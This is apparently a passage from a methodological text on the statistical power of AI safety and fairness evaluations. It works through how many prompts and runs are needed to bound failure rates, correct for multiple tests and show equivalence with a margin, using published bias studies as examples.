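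Showing that one model's failure rate is below 1% or 0.1% takes about a sixteenth as many prompts as detecting a halving of that rate. By the exact version of the rule of three, a model that fails on 1% of prompts would pass all of 299 independent prompts just under 5% of the time, so 299 prompts with no failures are enough to reject that rate. Rejecting a rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 prompts.

AdvBench is thus large enough to show that a model fails less than 1% of the time, but it could rarely show that the rate had fallen from 1% to 0.5%. It is too small to do either for rarer failures. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% would have a 59.4% chance of passing all 520 prompts, so passing them all could not rule out that rate.

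The test must also give a safe model a good chance of passing. A model with a failure rate of 0.5% satisfies a limit of 1%, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 prompts without a failure. An evaluator who expects a few failures needs a larger test and an interval that allows for them.

Kaur also calculates that a model that fails 0.5% of the time is about 14 times as likely to pass all 520 prompts as one that fails 1% of the time. If the two rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, it is only 1.3 times as likely, so passing every prompt is almost no evidence that a model has the lower rate.

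An evaluator can use this ratio to decide how many prompts a test needs, given how harmful each kind of mistake would be. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and that before the test the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A clean result then justifies release only if it is at least 100 times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one. This takes 915 prompts if the unsafe model fails 1% of the time and the safe model 0.5%, but 9,204 if the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%. In Kaur's view, evaluators should stop asking for larger benchmarks for the rarest harms and rely on other kinds of evidence.

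### Trading prompts against runs in practice

Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, report a power analysis that includes repeated runs. They test whether AI agents treat people differently in hiring, lending and medical triage. Each profile has a matched set of six versions that differ only in the name, which suggests a race and gender. The agent scores each version several times.

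Morla and colleagues simulated their own significance test for an effect that lowers one group's scores by half the standard deviation of the noise between runs. The power was 97% with either 50 matched sets and two runs or 36 sets and three runs. The two designs require similar numbers of runs for each of the six groups, 100 and 108 respectively. They prefer 36 sets with three runs because the third run gives a better estimate of the noise, which they need for another of their statistics. They regard two runs as the minimum for estimating it.

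Prompts and runs are nearly interchangeable here because the statistical model assumes that a name has the same effect on every profile. That makes ω² zero, so only the product nK matters. If a name lowers the scores of borderline candidates but not strong ones, ω² is above zero and the design with 50 sets gains an advantage. Safety evaluators should be cautious about treating prompts and runs as interchangeable, because a model update rarely affects all requests equally.

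*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, February 2026) instead used many prompts and ran each version once. The study looks for biases that affect a model's decisions but do not appear in its written reasoning. For each possible bias, the researchers created pairs of applications that differ in one attribute, such as the applicant's religion, and compared the model's decisions with McNemar's test.

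They tested about 30 to 190 possible biases per model, so they divided the 5% significance level by the number of tests, which left about 0.1% for each. With 1,000 to 2,000 pairs, they could detect a difference of about 4 to 5 points with 80% power, assuming the two decisions differ in 20% of pairs. With 1,600 pairs, the smallest detectable difference is 3.1 points at the ordinary 5% level and 4.6 points at the stricter level.

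A safety benchmark that tests many kinds of harm separately has the same problem. With 20 categories and the same correction, each category needs about 1.9 times as many prompts as a single test would. An evaluator who cares mainly about the overall rate can avoid needing the extra prompts by naming the comparison of overall rates as the main test in advance.

The biases that Arcuschin and colleagues found averaged 3.4 points, which is below their typical detectable effect. Such small biases can still be found because a test with low power detects some small effects, and because power is higher when fewer pairs have differing decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues describe the sizes as lower bounds because their strict methods suppress borderline findings, but that argument applies better to the number of biases than to their sizes. A small effect is more likely to pass a strict threshold when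 chance has made it look larger, so the reported sizes may be too high. An underpowered benchmark can exaggerate the safety changes it detects for the same reason.

### When a test finds no significant change

A non-significant result does not show that a model's safety is unchanged. In the illustration with 520 prompts and one run each, suppose the new version's measured unsafe rate is 1.5 points higher. The 95% interval for the change runs from −0.3 to +3.3 points, so the result is not significant, but it is compatible with a rise in the unsafe rate from 5% to more than 8%.

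For lending and triage, Morla and colleagues ran most tests of their main model on 12 matched sets with three runs. This design would detect an effect of 0.8 standard deviations 92% of the time but one of 0.5 only 48% of the time. They therefore treat a nonsignificant result as evidence against large effects and weak evidence against moderate ones.

To show that a change is negligible, the evaluator must first choose an equivalence margin, which is the limit beyond which a change would matter. If the whole confidence interval for the change lies between minus the margin and plus the margin, the data support the claim that the change is negligible. The evaluator may only need to show that the new version is not worse by more than the margin, in which case only the upper end of the interval matters. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test.

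The table shows four possible results with a margin of one point, where a positive change means more unsafe answers.

| 95% interval for the change | Significant? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 to +3.3 points | No | The test cannot tell whether safety changed by more than the margin |
| −0.6 to +0.9 points | No | Any change is smaller than the margin |
| +0.1 to +0.8 points | Yes | The model is less safe, but by less than the margin |
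| +1.2 to +2.8 points | Yes | The model is less safe by more than the margin |

In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) used a margin to test whether emotional stories influence language models' decisions. Eight models decided cases in lending, emergency medicine and university grade appeals according to explicit rules. Each case included either an emotional story or a neutral text of similar length, both irrelevant under the rules. The emotional stories changed the approval rate by −0.1 points on average, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to +1.4. The whole interval lies within the 3-point margin they chose.

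They justify the margin by comparing it with what institutions already tolerate: a regulatory threshold of 4 to 5 points for differences in loan approvals, disagreement of about 5% between medical staff who assign emergency priorities, and grade-rounding policies of 2 to 3%. In an additional test on immigration cases, the stories raised approvals by 0.8 points, which was statistically significant but well within the margin.

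The study also shows why a minimum detectable effect must be calculated for the comparison being tested. Chun and Elkins report that 20 repeats per condition could detect only differences of at least 44 points, and that a conventional significance test could not distinguish "no effect" from "underpowered". The 44-point figure applies to comparing 20 responses with 20 others, but their main result combines 14,618 responses, and the width of its interval implies a detectable effect of about 2.2 points.

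But all those responses come from nine basic cases. A claim about rule-based decisions in general needs an interval that treats the cases as the independent units, and nine is a small sample. Chun and Elkins acknowledge that nine cases give them little power to detect differences between cases, and recommend expanding the benchmark.

One of the eight models, Mistral 7B, had an interval from −4.5 to −0.5 points. This excludes zero but extends beyond the margin, so the data suggest an effect but don't show whether it is negligible. Chun and Elkins treat the finding as tentative because this model more often failed to give a valid answer with the neutral text than with the emotional story.

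A margin of 3 percentage points would be too wide for many safety tests. If the old version fails 1% of the time, that margin would allow the unsafe rate to quadruple. An evaluator can instead base the margin on the model's expected use. If the model will receive a million requests like those in the benchmark, each additional percentage point means 10,000 more unsafe answers. The evaluator should set the margin before seeing the results, because a margin chosen afterwards can be made wide enough to fit almost any non-significant change.

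Showing that a change is smaller than a given size takes at least as much data as detecting a change of that size, if the evaluator uses a 95% interval. Suppose the two versions in the illustration with five runs per prompt are equally safe. The evaluator needs 1,044 prompts for an 80% chance that the upper end of the interval falls below one point. Detecting a one-point change takes the same number, because in both cases the interval must separate two values one point apart. For an 80% chance that the whole interval lies between −1 and +1 point, the evaluator needs about 1,400 prompts.
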